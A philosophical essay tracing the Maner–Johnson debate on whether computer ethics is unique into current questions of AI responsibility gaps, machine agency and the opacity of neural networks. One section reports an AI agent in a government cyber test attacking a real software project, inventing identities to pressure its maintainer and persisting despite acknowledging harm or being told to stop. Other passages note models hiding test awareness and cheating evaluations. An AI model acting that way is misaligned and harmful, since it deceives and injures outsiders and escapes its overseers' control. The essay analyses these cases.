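# How Walter Maner's uniqueness debate prefigured arguments over whether AI ethics is new

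## What Walter Maner and Deborah Johnson disagreed about

Computer ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with moral problems arising from the design and use of computers. Walter Maner, an American philosopher, named the field in 1976, and almost from the start people disagreed about whether it had its own subject matter. Maner held that computers create some moral problems that had never existed before. Deborah Johnson, then his colleague, replied that computers only give old problems a new form. Philosophers call their dispute the uniqueness debate.

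Current arguments about AI are similar. People ask whether a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, whether opaque and widely copied systems differ in kind from older technology, and whether AI ethics should be a separate field. This resemblance does not show that the first debate influenced the later ones. Its extent depends on what Maner and Johnson claimed, and both claimed less than a one-line summary suggests.

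### From a medical ethics course to a debate in print

Our account of Maner and Johnson's first conversations comes from Terrell Bynum, a philosopher who helped Maner publish his teaching materials and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. In 1976 Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. He noticed that his cases often became more complicated, or changed character, when computers were involved, and a few of the resulting problems seemed to him wholly new. He proposed a field that would study problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". Johnson, who worked in the same philosophy department, was interested but did not believe any of the problems were wholly new. They went through cases together, and Johnson granted only that computers gave old problems "a new twist".

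Bynum's account of the conversations is second-hand, since he was not there. He writes in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000) that he came to the subject in 1978 as a participant in one of Maner's workshops. His account fits what Maner and Johnson later published. Maner confirms the date and the three-part definition in a note to his main paper on the question, *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), and recalls that neither philosophers nor computer scientists showed much interest at first.

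The disagreement reached print slowly. Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics* appeared in 1985 and described the field's problems as new versions of standard ones. Maner set out his full argument in a 1995 lecture, published it in 1996 and revised it in 1999, when the journal *Etica & Politica* printed the revision in a special issue that also included an essay by Johnson. People now discuss versions of the positions from some twenty years after the original debate at Old Dominion, which may be tidier than what was said there.

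### What both took from James Moor

By then both could draw on James Moor. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he started from the observation that computers let people do things they could not do before, so there is often no adequate rule for whether they should. He called this gap a policy vacuum. People can seldom fill it just by looking up the right principle, because they may not yet know what they are dealing with. He called this further difficulty a conceptual muddle.

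Moor's example is a legislator who wants to protect computer programs and has to decide whether a program is the expression of an idea (traditionally a matter for copyright), a process (a matter for patents), or something more like an algorithm that nobody owns. The choice even settles some of the facts, such as whether two programs count as the same one. Stealing a computer from an office raises no such doubts, and Moor left that case to ordinary law and ethics.

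Moor attributed the many vacuums to a property of computers he called logical malleability. People can shape a computer to do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations, so its uses have no obvious limit.

Each side could find support in Moor's view. Moor wrote that computers raise special ethical issues and called computer ethics a discipline in its own right, and Maner cites him for the special status of computers. But Moor also held that general ethical theory supplies the categories for judging policies. He said that new values emerge as computers open new possibilities, though his example, the value people now place on creating software, hardly requires a new theory. Years later, in *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, the opening chapter of a later edition of her textbook, Johnson called Moor's view the "standard account" and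 reported something like a consensus behind it.

### Maner's case for new problems

Maner thought policy vacuums were not a sufficient basis for computer ethics. He pointed out that they are temporary, so anyone who studies them must keep moving on to new ones. Some hard cases also arise because existing policies conflict, and writing more policy would not resolve them. He looked instead for a domain that belonged to computer ethics alone, and distinguished two claims about it. The weaker claim is that computing transforms some old moral issues so much that they need separate study, and the stronger is that it creates entirely new moral issues that arise nowhere else. He thought the weaker claim was enough to justify the field, but devoted most of his effort to the stronger one.

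Both the 1996 paper and its revision, Maner's *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, rank six possible reasons for studying computer ethics, from weakest to strongest:

1. It makes people behave like responsible professionals. (Maner rejects this as close to indoctrination.)
2. It teaches people to avoid abuse and catastrophe. (He rejects this too, since horror stories offer no model of good conduct.)
3. Computing keeps creating temporary policy vacuums. (Sufficient, but with the drawbacks above.)
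4. Computing permanently transforms certain issues, such as intellectual property. (The weaker view.)
5. Computing creates novel issues. (The stronger view.)
6. The novel and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a field. (A hope, which he admitted the field had not yet met.)

Maner considers an issue unique if computer technology has a primary and essential part in it, if it exploits some property that only this technology has, and if it would not have arisen without the technology's essential involvement. He loosens the last condition for some of his examples, claiming only that the issue would not have arisen "in its present, highly altered form". This change is important because Johnson never denied that computers alter the form of moral issues.

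To show that the computer's part is essential, Maner reports that he cannot find a satisfactory analogy. He defines a satisfactory analogy as a case that involves a machine other than a computer and whose moral intuitions carry over readily.

Maner's opening example concerns the fixed-size "words" in which computers store whole numbers. In a 16-bit word with one bit reserved for the sign, the largest number is 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767. A hospital system in Washington, D.C., stored dates as the number of days since 1 January 1900. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and overflowed the word. The entire system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time.

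A car's mechanical odometer also has a limit, and rolls over to zeros after 99,999.9 kilometres. Maner accepts this as an analogy, but not a satisfactory one, because nothing critical depends on the reading and the car drives on. To match the hospital case, the engine, brakes and wheels would have to stop working too. Maner knows of no non-computer machine with a comparable failure, and concludes that the hospital case meets all three conditions.

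In 1996 Maner had also considered a closer match, the mechanical adding machine, which overflows exactly as a computer does. He rejected the comparison because he regarded adding machines as primitive computers. If a critic insisted on it, he would adopt the weaker view that computing had at least radically altered the form and scope of the problem.

Maner's hospital example supports less than he claims. The odometer isn't tightly coupled to the rest of the car, but other parts are, such as the timing belt, which stops the engine at once when it snaps. More importantly, Maner never says which moral question the overflow raises. The obvious one is whether somebody did wrong by building a date counter that would foreseeably run out and letting the care of patients depend on it. Engineers faced such questions long before they had computers.

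Five of Maner's other seven examples rest on the complexity, speed, cheapness, perfect copying and discreteness of computation. Another, on malleability, suits his argument better because it concerns a duty instead of a breakdown. A person who cannot move anything below the neck can operate a computer with a head pointer and small changes to the software. Maner argues that society therefore owes such people access to computers, and that no bicycle or elevator creates as general an obligation because neither adapts as easily. The duty is real, but it looks like a familiar duty to help, made more pressing by a machine that makes help easier to give. In the 1999 version, Maner himself derives it "on Kantian grounds", from an eighteenth-century moral theory. In the remaining example, about records stored on obsolete media, he concedes that the underlying issue is as old as civilization and mainly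 defends the weaker view.

A deeper difficulty is that the test allows only other machines as analogues, a restriction for which Maner gives no argument. A comparison with an animal, an employee or a company therefore cannot defeat a claim of uniqueness, even if our intuitions carry over readily. Suppose a hospital depended on a clerk who alone understood the appointment book, and the clerk fell ill. Most people would know how to judge the managers who had allowed this, and could judge the managers of the Washington system in much the same way. Maner's rule excludes the comparison because the clerk is not a machine. An issue can therefore pass the test while having a close counterpart elsewhere in moral life, which is awkward for the view that the new issues "do not surface in other areas".

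Maner limited his claims to serial computers of von Neumann architecture, which hold their program in memory and carry out its instructions one after another. He said other designs, such as the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, might have different unique properties. Uniqueness in his sense is thus relative to the prevailing technology, and extending his argument to another kind of machine requires a new search for analogues.

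### Johnson's case for new species

In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson argues against what she calls the traditionalist account, the view that the old rules are enough. On this account, people fill a policy vacuum by applying existing norms to the new situation. She agrees that people often do so, and often sensibly. When she writes an email she imagines a letter or a phone call, and when someone gets into her computer files she thinks of a burglar in her house.

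But she finds the account too mechanical. How much privacy people should expect in an email depends on whether it is more like a letter, a postcard or a telephone conversation, and the old norms do not settle which. She also objects on moral grounds that anyone who always copies existing arrangements onto a new technology assumes those arrangements were ideal and gives up the chance of better ones.

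Johnson's main illustration is software ownership. Patent, copyright and trade secrecy law all predated computers, but lawyers had great trouble applying them to programs because nothing with the same characteristics had existed before. A program might be an expression of an idea, or a process for changing the internal structure of a machine. It might also be a series of "mental steps" that a person could in principle think through, and so unfit for anyone to own. Johnson holds that the question of what a program was had no predetermined right answer. When policy makers decided that copyright applied, and later that patent law applied to certain programs, they partly made software what it is.

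In Johnson's genus-species account, computer-ethical issues are new species of familiar moral issues such as privacy, property and harm. For software, the genus is ownership, because people want to own and control what they can profit from, and programs are profitable. The species is new because before computers nobody could have conceived that a sequence of steps translated into ones and zeros might have value, and because software has features that other property lacks.

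Johnson argues that new species appear because computers change the "instrumentation" of human action, meaning the physical events that make up an act. Sometimes the change is morally trivial, as when a writer produces the same text with a pencil, a typewriter or a computer. In other cases it alters the moral character of what people do. Someone alone in a room can press a few keys and release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. A customer of a computerised business leaves a lasting record of each purchase, which the business can combine with others into a profile. Moral norms fit such acts badly because they developed in a world with a different instrumentation. Johnson does not think computers are exceptional in this respect, since guns, aeroplanes and electricity also changed what people can do by moving their bodies.

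Johnson's argument rests on the premise that ethical issues are "always about human beings", their interests, their conflicts and the harm they suffer. She supports it with a thought experiment. If creatures from outer space arrived and behaved strangely, people could call the behaviour immoral only if it connected with norms they already had, such as those against killing or lying. This is a fair point about how people recognise a moral issue, but the norms they use to recognise it may not be enough to resolve it.

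### Objections to both

Herman Tavani, who published on the uniqueness debate in 2002 and 2005, identified a gap in Maner's reasoning. His textbook, *Ethics and Technology*, has a section distinguishing unique technological features from unique ethical issues, and McKinlay (2017) summarizes the objection in *Introduction to Cyberethics*, lecture notes on an earlier edition. Even if computers have generated issues that did not exist before and could not have existed without them, it is a fallacy to conclude that any of these issues is unique as an ethical issue. McKinlay gives the example of online bullying, where anonymity and ease of use may be distinctive of the medium but the ethical issue is still bullying.

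Maner states the disputed step almost word for word in the abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, where he claims that some issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". He has the beginnings of a reply, because he also asks whether moral intuitions carry over from an analogue, which is a question about ethics as well as engineering. The reply would be strong if he had searched the whole of moral life for analogues, but he searched only among machines, so he cannot tell a new moral issue from an old one that involves machines for the first time.

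Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, found that none of the examples is "uncontroversially unique". They say this in one sentence without discussing each case, and few claims in philosophy are uncontroversial, so the verdict depends mostly on the reason they add. They argue that it would be very surprising if a significant moral issue belonged to one limited area and had no connection with the rest of ethics, and that this does not happen in medical, business or environmental ethics. A defender of Maner might answer that unique cases will appear as computing develops. Floridi and Sanders call that answer safe but uninteresting, since no evidence could count against it.

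Johnson is open to the same complaint. Floridi and Sanders observe that her metaphor hides the disagreement without resolving it, because a new species might differ from its ancestors slightly or so radically that it needs its own approach. A counterexample would have to be a recognisably ethical issue that touched no familiar moral idea. But Johnson holds that people cannot recognise an issue as ethical unless it touches one, so any proposed counterexample either belongs to an existing genus or is not recognisably ethical. A genus as broad as harm can include nearly anything. Biologists can check an odd specimen against the defining traits of a genus and sometimes have to set up a new one, but Johnson lists no such traits. She also allows that new species may straddle several categories or challenge them, so a bad fit does not refute her either.

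No case, then, seems able to refute "new species" as a factual claim. It works better as advice about method, and Johnson comes close to offering it that way when she describes her account as one of how people identify, classify and address ethical issues. Advice can fail, and if analysts kept treating some issue as a matter of privacy or harm and kept arriving at answers that nobody could accept, they would have good reason to stop following it.

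Johnson's premise about human beings is also more open to dispute than she suggests. Floridi and Sanders point to bioethics and environmental ethics, where many writers hold that any form of life can have moral claims. People who reject her premise will be readier than she is to find new ethical issues.

### What still divided them

By the end of the 1990s, Maner and Johnson disagreed less than the labels "unique" and "not unique" suggest. Maner's 1976 definition had included problems that computers merely aggravate. In 1996 he wrote that he no longer thought such problems deserved special status, which conceded the cases where Johnson's "new twist" had been most obviously right. Johnson accepted that computers raise questions nobody had asked before and that these can strain the old categories. The two were close on intellectual property, for example. Maner lists it among the issues that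 computing has permanently transformed, and Johnson uses software ownership as her model of a new species.

Maner and Johnson still disagreed about whether computers required new ethical principles. Maner concluded that the lack of good analogies "forces us to discover new moral values, formulate new moral principles". Johnson saw no need for new ethical theories or systems, only for applying traditional principles in a way that accounts for what is special about the technology.

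*Foundational issues in information ethics* (Himma, 2007) distinguishes two ways existing principles might fail to settle a case. They might not cover it, so that even a perfectly intelligent observer could not use them to resolve it. Or they might cover it, but people lack a helpful analogy and cannot see how they apply. Himma reads Maner as making the second claim, and Maner's examples support that at most. A demand for new principles needs the first, stronger claim. Maner does derive duties from his examples, such as making computers accessible and testing software thoroughly, but these are applications of principles people already held.

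Johnson's confidence that the old theories can be extended to cover new problems is partly a prediction, and Floridi and Sanders questioned it for problems that nobody had foreseen. Maner could have settled the matter with a case in which no familiar principle gives an acceptable answer, even when applied by people who fully understand the machine. He did not produce one, though Johnson did not show that such a case is impossible.

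## Responsibility and agency when a machine learns to act

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described something close to the case Maner lacked. He argued that learning machines will cause harms for which people cannot fairly hold anyone responsible, and that traditional ideas about responsibility cannot deal with such harms. If he is right, familiar principles sometimes fail even when everyone understands the machine as well as anyone could.

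### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. A person must know the relevant facts about what she is doing and be able to choose among alternatives. With machines, he argues, control depends on prediction. An operating manual describes what a device will do in normal use, and so transfers control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. A machine that keeps learning has no fixed set of behaviours for a manual to describe. Neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be responsible. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because fixed programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control and automated diagnosis.

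Matthias thinks programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. With reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, the machine may also keep changing while it is in use. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower but leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

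The strength of the argument depends on how much a person must predict to be held responsible. The elevator's makers could not foresee this particular failure, but they knew there would be failures because, as Matthias himself says, errors are a precondition of learning by trial and error. In another of his examples, a program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, and its programmer has deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. The programmer cannot predict which healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis, but he has knowingly chosen a design that will give some of them one.

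Matthias answers in a footnote that statistical knowledge doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But people rarely demand a guarantee before holding someone responsible for a risk. A brewer who knows that one bottle in ten thousand will burst is still responsible for selling the bottles, even without knowing which ones will burst.

In the remaining cases, makers and operators took all reasonable care and harm came anyway. People have long lived with such cases, as Matthias's first example shows. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Matthias believes that learning machines will produce many more cases without a responsible person, and that this threatens both morality and liability law. He may be right, but more blameless accidents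 would not by themselves be a new kind of moral problem.

### The opposite lesson from the same premise

Matthias argues that unpredictability excuses the engineer, but Maner had already argued that it adds to the engineer's duties. In his example about complexity, Maner describes software whose behaviour confounds the people who wrote it. Aeroplanes are complex too, he says, but engineers build them according to known physical laws, and no comparable laws govern software. Engineers can't test software exhaustively either, because by his calculation a routine that accepts only a name, an address and a phone number would need about 10⁶⁶ test cases. He concludes that software engineers have special responsibilities to test their programs and a moral duty to find better ways of doing so.

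Matthias and Maner can both be right, because Matthias asks whom to blame after a harm and Maner asks what engineers owe people beforehand. Maner's duties narrow the responsibility gap Matthias describes, since an engineer who skipped tests is to blame for a fault those tests would have caught. The gap doesn't close, because an engineer who did everything she could may not be to blame for a fault that remains.

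None of Maner's eight examples involves a responsibility gap or a machine agent. The closest is his example about speed, in which trading programs that follow similar rules drive share prices down together. No single trader causes the fall, but Maner asks only whether it could have happened without computers. His argument resembles Matthias's in form, since both men identify a property that earlier machines lacked and infer that existing moral ideas cannot cope with the result. Matthias cites neither Maner nor Johnson, and his paper gives no sign that he took this form of argument from the uniqueness debate.

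### Whether there is a gap

Johnson took part in both disputes. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), she argues that any responsibility gap would result from human choices. Engineers and companies decide how a machine learns and whether to release it before they understand it, and societies decide who must answer when it fails. People negotiate these arrangements while a technology is still developing, so its complexity alone cannot determine who will be responsible. She had made a similar argument about software, that policy makers partly defined it by deciding how the law should treat it.

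Recent work on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, supports her. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes technical systems and shared protocols that would, among other things, tie an agent's actions to a person or company. If nobody builds these systems, people harmed by an agent may be unable to find anyone to hold to account.

Johnson's reply works better for liability than for blame, because a legislature can require a company to pay for its machine's errors but cannot make a careful engineer deserve blame for them.

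Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, such as attributing an act to a person's character, asking for reasons, or imposing a sanction. When one of these is unavailable, others usually remain. After an accident, people can demand an explanation from the manufacturer, or make it pay compensation, without first finding a guilty individual. This describes actual practice well but does not fully answer Matthias, who worried about the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control.

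*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), divides the problem into four gaps. They read Matthias as describing a culpability gap, in which nobody is a fair target of blame. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their part in what a system did, and a public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain it to citizens. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design and use a system do not recognise or cannot meet their duties to prevent harm. Maner's demand for better testing concerns this last gap, so a person can accept that demand and still think Matthias was right about culpability.

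Some of these gaps are older than learned systems. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) lists four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for computer failures: too many people contribute to a program, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. None of these requires a machine that learns. The article appeared in the same journal and year as Maner's main paper, and Maner did not list this responsibility problem among his unique issues.

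### Whether the machine can be a moral agent

If no person is responsible for a harm, perhaps the machine is. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defend a version of this idea that does not require machines to have minds. They call a system an agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). They consider an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

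Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. A program that improves at noughts and crosses looks adaptable to someone who sees only its moves, but someone who can read its code sees that it follows the same fixed rules throughout.

Floridi and Sanders's definition does little to fill Matthias's responsibility gap. They separate being the source of an evil, which they call accountability, from being responsible for it, and they attribute only accountability to artificial agents. They suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting the agent as sanctions, but engineers already do these things to faulty machines without thinking of them as punishment.

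Johnson took the other side in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She defends the traditional account of action, in which behaviour counts as an action only if it is caused by the agent's own mental state of intending to act. She holds that computers have no such states. Unlike rocks and rivers, however, they embody the intentions of the people who design and use them. She calls them moral entities because they are components of what people do.

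This position follows from Johnson's earlier premise that ethical issues are always about human beings, if one reads the premise strictly. On that reading, a wrong is something one human being does to another, and a machine can only be part of how it happens.

This strict reading conflicts with her thought experiment about creatures from outer space, in which non-human beings can do wrong. On a looser reading, her premise limits whose interests matter but not who can be an agent, so her case against computers rests entirely on their lack of intendings.

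Rejecting the premise does not by itself make computers moral agents. Many people reject it because they think animals' interests matter, but few of them blame animals for what they do. Still, Johnson could no longer exclude a machine just because it is not human. A machine that did qualify would raise questions that do not obviously fit her familiar categories, such as what it would mean to forgive it, and Maner's stronger view would have a serious candidate for a unique problem. The machine's makers would not be excused, since two parties can be responsible for the same harm.

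### An airline's chatbot

One company has tried to distance itself from its own software in this way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

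The tribunal rejected this and applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that the information on its website was accurate, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not done so. The customer received about 800 Canadian dollars.

The decision supports a warning by Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate how far existing regulation reaches. But it is weak evidence against Matthias. The tribunal handles small claims and does not bind other courts. It also had no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a learned system. And the airline could have prevented this error by checking the chatbot's answers against its policy.

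### A security test in July 2026

A harder case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Most of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

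AISI found no resulting harm, so strictly speaking no responsibility gap opened. But who would have been responsible if the maintainer had accepted the code? Our answer applies the ideas above and is not a finding by AISI or Anthropic.

AISI did not expect an agent to target real people, but it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It concedes that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and was too slow to reassess it. An earlier AISI analysis had found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. AISI could therefore foresee that some agent would depart from the intended approach, though perhaps not that it would deceive strangers.

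AISI could also have limited the conduct, which began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failure common to this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring.

Anthropic had less control over the test but more over the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so the company had an unnoticed warning in its records before the AISI test.

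Later experiments show that informing the model was not enough to prevent the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

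AISI had given no such instruction in July, and these results suggest that one would have helped a great deal but would not have been reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no detailed information about the training. If they are right, the cause lies partly in how Anthropic trained the model and has little to do with learning in operation, the feature Matthias stressed most, because language models normally stop learning before anyone uses them.

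A defective product is the only familiar analogue that would pass Maner's test, since the others are not machines. The analogy carries over fairly well. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design without having predicted the particular accident, and Anthropic plainly did not want this behaviour. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company itself called it severe. The analogy weakens because AISI had removed safeguards that come with the models Anthropic releases to the public. Anthropic and AISI would probably share responsibility, much as a carmaker might with a test driver who had disconnected the brakes.

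The employee is a better analogue for the deception. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), the House of Lords held a law firm liable for a fraud its clerk had committed on a client without the firm's knowledge. But employers also rely on an employee's understanding and on her fear of dismissal. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, which act quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret. An employee who says that an act would injure a stranger has usually given some assurance that she will not do it, but in the AISI experiments the same answer from Mythos 5 was no guide to its conduct. The clerk can also take some of the blame, but if Johnson is right about machine agency, the model cannot.

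The animal analogy best captures what the people in charge needed to know. Under the traditional common-law rule, a keeper who knew his dog was dangerous was liable for its bite, even if he could not predict when or whom it would bite. Since July 2026, AISI and Anthropic have been in much the same position. But a dog's owner knows roughly what dogs can do, and nobody knows AI agents that well. AISI has since adopted a rule that does not depend on such knowledge. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

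Johnson's genus-species account fits this result well. The duty to control something dangerous is old, but the dangerous thing can now deceive strangers to finish a task. Maner could correctly reply that no machine other than a computer has ever done this, but the employee analogy still helps a good deal in deciding who should be held responsible.

Matthias would need a different incident to support his argument. Suppose AISI had restricted internet access, watched every run and forbidden contact with outsiders, and an agent had still found a way to injure someone. The law could make AISI or Anthropic pay, but it might be hard to find anyone who deserved blame.

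## The opacity and scale of learned systems: a difference of degree or of kind

Matthias's argument depends on the claim that learning machines are harder to predict than older software. But Maner thought ordinary programs were already beyond anyone's full understanding. He wrote of programs whose behaviour "defies inspection, defies understanding", and pointed out that someone can understand a program's code and still not know how it works when it runs.

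His illustration, borrowed from Moor, is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois proved it by breaking the problem into thousands of cases, which took computers more than a thousand hours to check. Anyone can learn the general structure of the proof and examine any particular part of the calculation, but nobody can examine all of it.

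Maner calculated 10⁶⁶ test cases for a simple form with a 20-letter name, a 20-letter address and a 10-digit phone number, which allow 26⁴⁰ × 10¹⁰ combinations. He joked that if Noah had started testing them at a trillion a second when he left the ark, he would be less than one per cent finished. The actual fraction is far smaller, because in 5,000 years Noah would have run about 1.6 × 10²³ tests, or roughly one input in every 10⁴³.

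The number is less alarming than it looks. A piano can play far more than 10⁶⁶ different sequences of fifty notes, but a tuner just checks each key, relying on the keys to work the same way in any order. Programmers take a similar shortcut, as Maner acknowledges, by testing a few extreme values and some typical ones. This is safe if the program treats all the typical values alike, which a programmer can often confirm by reading the code. If the code only counts the letters in a name, it will treat Smith and Jones the same way.

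### What learning changes

With a trained neural network, reading the code no longer settles such questions. The code is fairly short and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. How the network treats a name depends on its weights, which may number in the billions and which nobody wrote as rules. Müller notes that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data such a system has used. A network that ranks job applicants could treat Smith and Jones differently even though nothing in its code would show it.

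Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, have compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The pseudonymous author testingthewaters quotes this comparison in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). The comparison is a little too hopeful, because somebody normally wrote the source code for a compiled program. A network's weights come from training, so there is no original text to recover, although there may still be an intelligible structure to find.

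Following the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, Maner argued that the smallest change in a digital computer can have drastic effects. For example, one missing character in a command sent the Soviet probe Phobos 1 tumbling through space. Learned systems are less strange in this respect than the programs Maner described. He thought this sensitivity to small changes was a special difficulty for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences and so must predict them. They could answer that they have always had to work with probabilities, since dropping a match can also have drastic effects.

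Neural networks often keep working when much of their activity is removed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an open language model's neurons, the small units that each combine many numbers into one. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' signals at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Few conventional programs would still work after comparable treatment. However, the researchers removed the weakest signals, and a small average increase in error can include serious failures on particular inputs.

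### How much people can read in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

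One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems as models improve.

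Some tools try to translate a model's internal numbers directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy describes a list of internal numbers in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training improves the reconstruction. When the researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so they checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

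Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about reading networks directly. Earlier work had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread this evidence. He estimates that in one language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. He calls his view a working hypothesis and admits the figure depends on what counts as one job.

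Two later results support him. Tigges and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model could use them to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage or a random one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

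The number of neurons remains a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

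If Goodfire's researchers are right, a network's opacity is coming to resemble that of the four-colour proof, in which people can examine any part but not the whole. Learned systems would then differ mainly in degree from the programs Maner discussed.

Mathematicians can have another program check a long proof, as Georges Gonthier did for the four-colour theorem in 2005, because they can state exactly what a correct proof is. Nobody can define a fair ranking of job applicants as exactly, and even a complete list of what each neuron in a learned system responds to would not supply that definition.

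### Whether people are any easier to read

Someone denied a credit card may never learn why, even if the lender's experts understand their system perfectly. Müller treats this as one form of opacity, and the experts' own inability to explain a learned system as another. A human loan officer can leave an applicant just as uninformed, and may not know her own reasons either.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that people apply a double standard to algorithms and human decision-makers. They review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent, and argue that in some respects AI performs only slightly worse than humans, or better. In their view, people may demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how well human decision-makers can explain themselves. Much human judgment rests on intuitions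 and hunches, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that led to their decisions.

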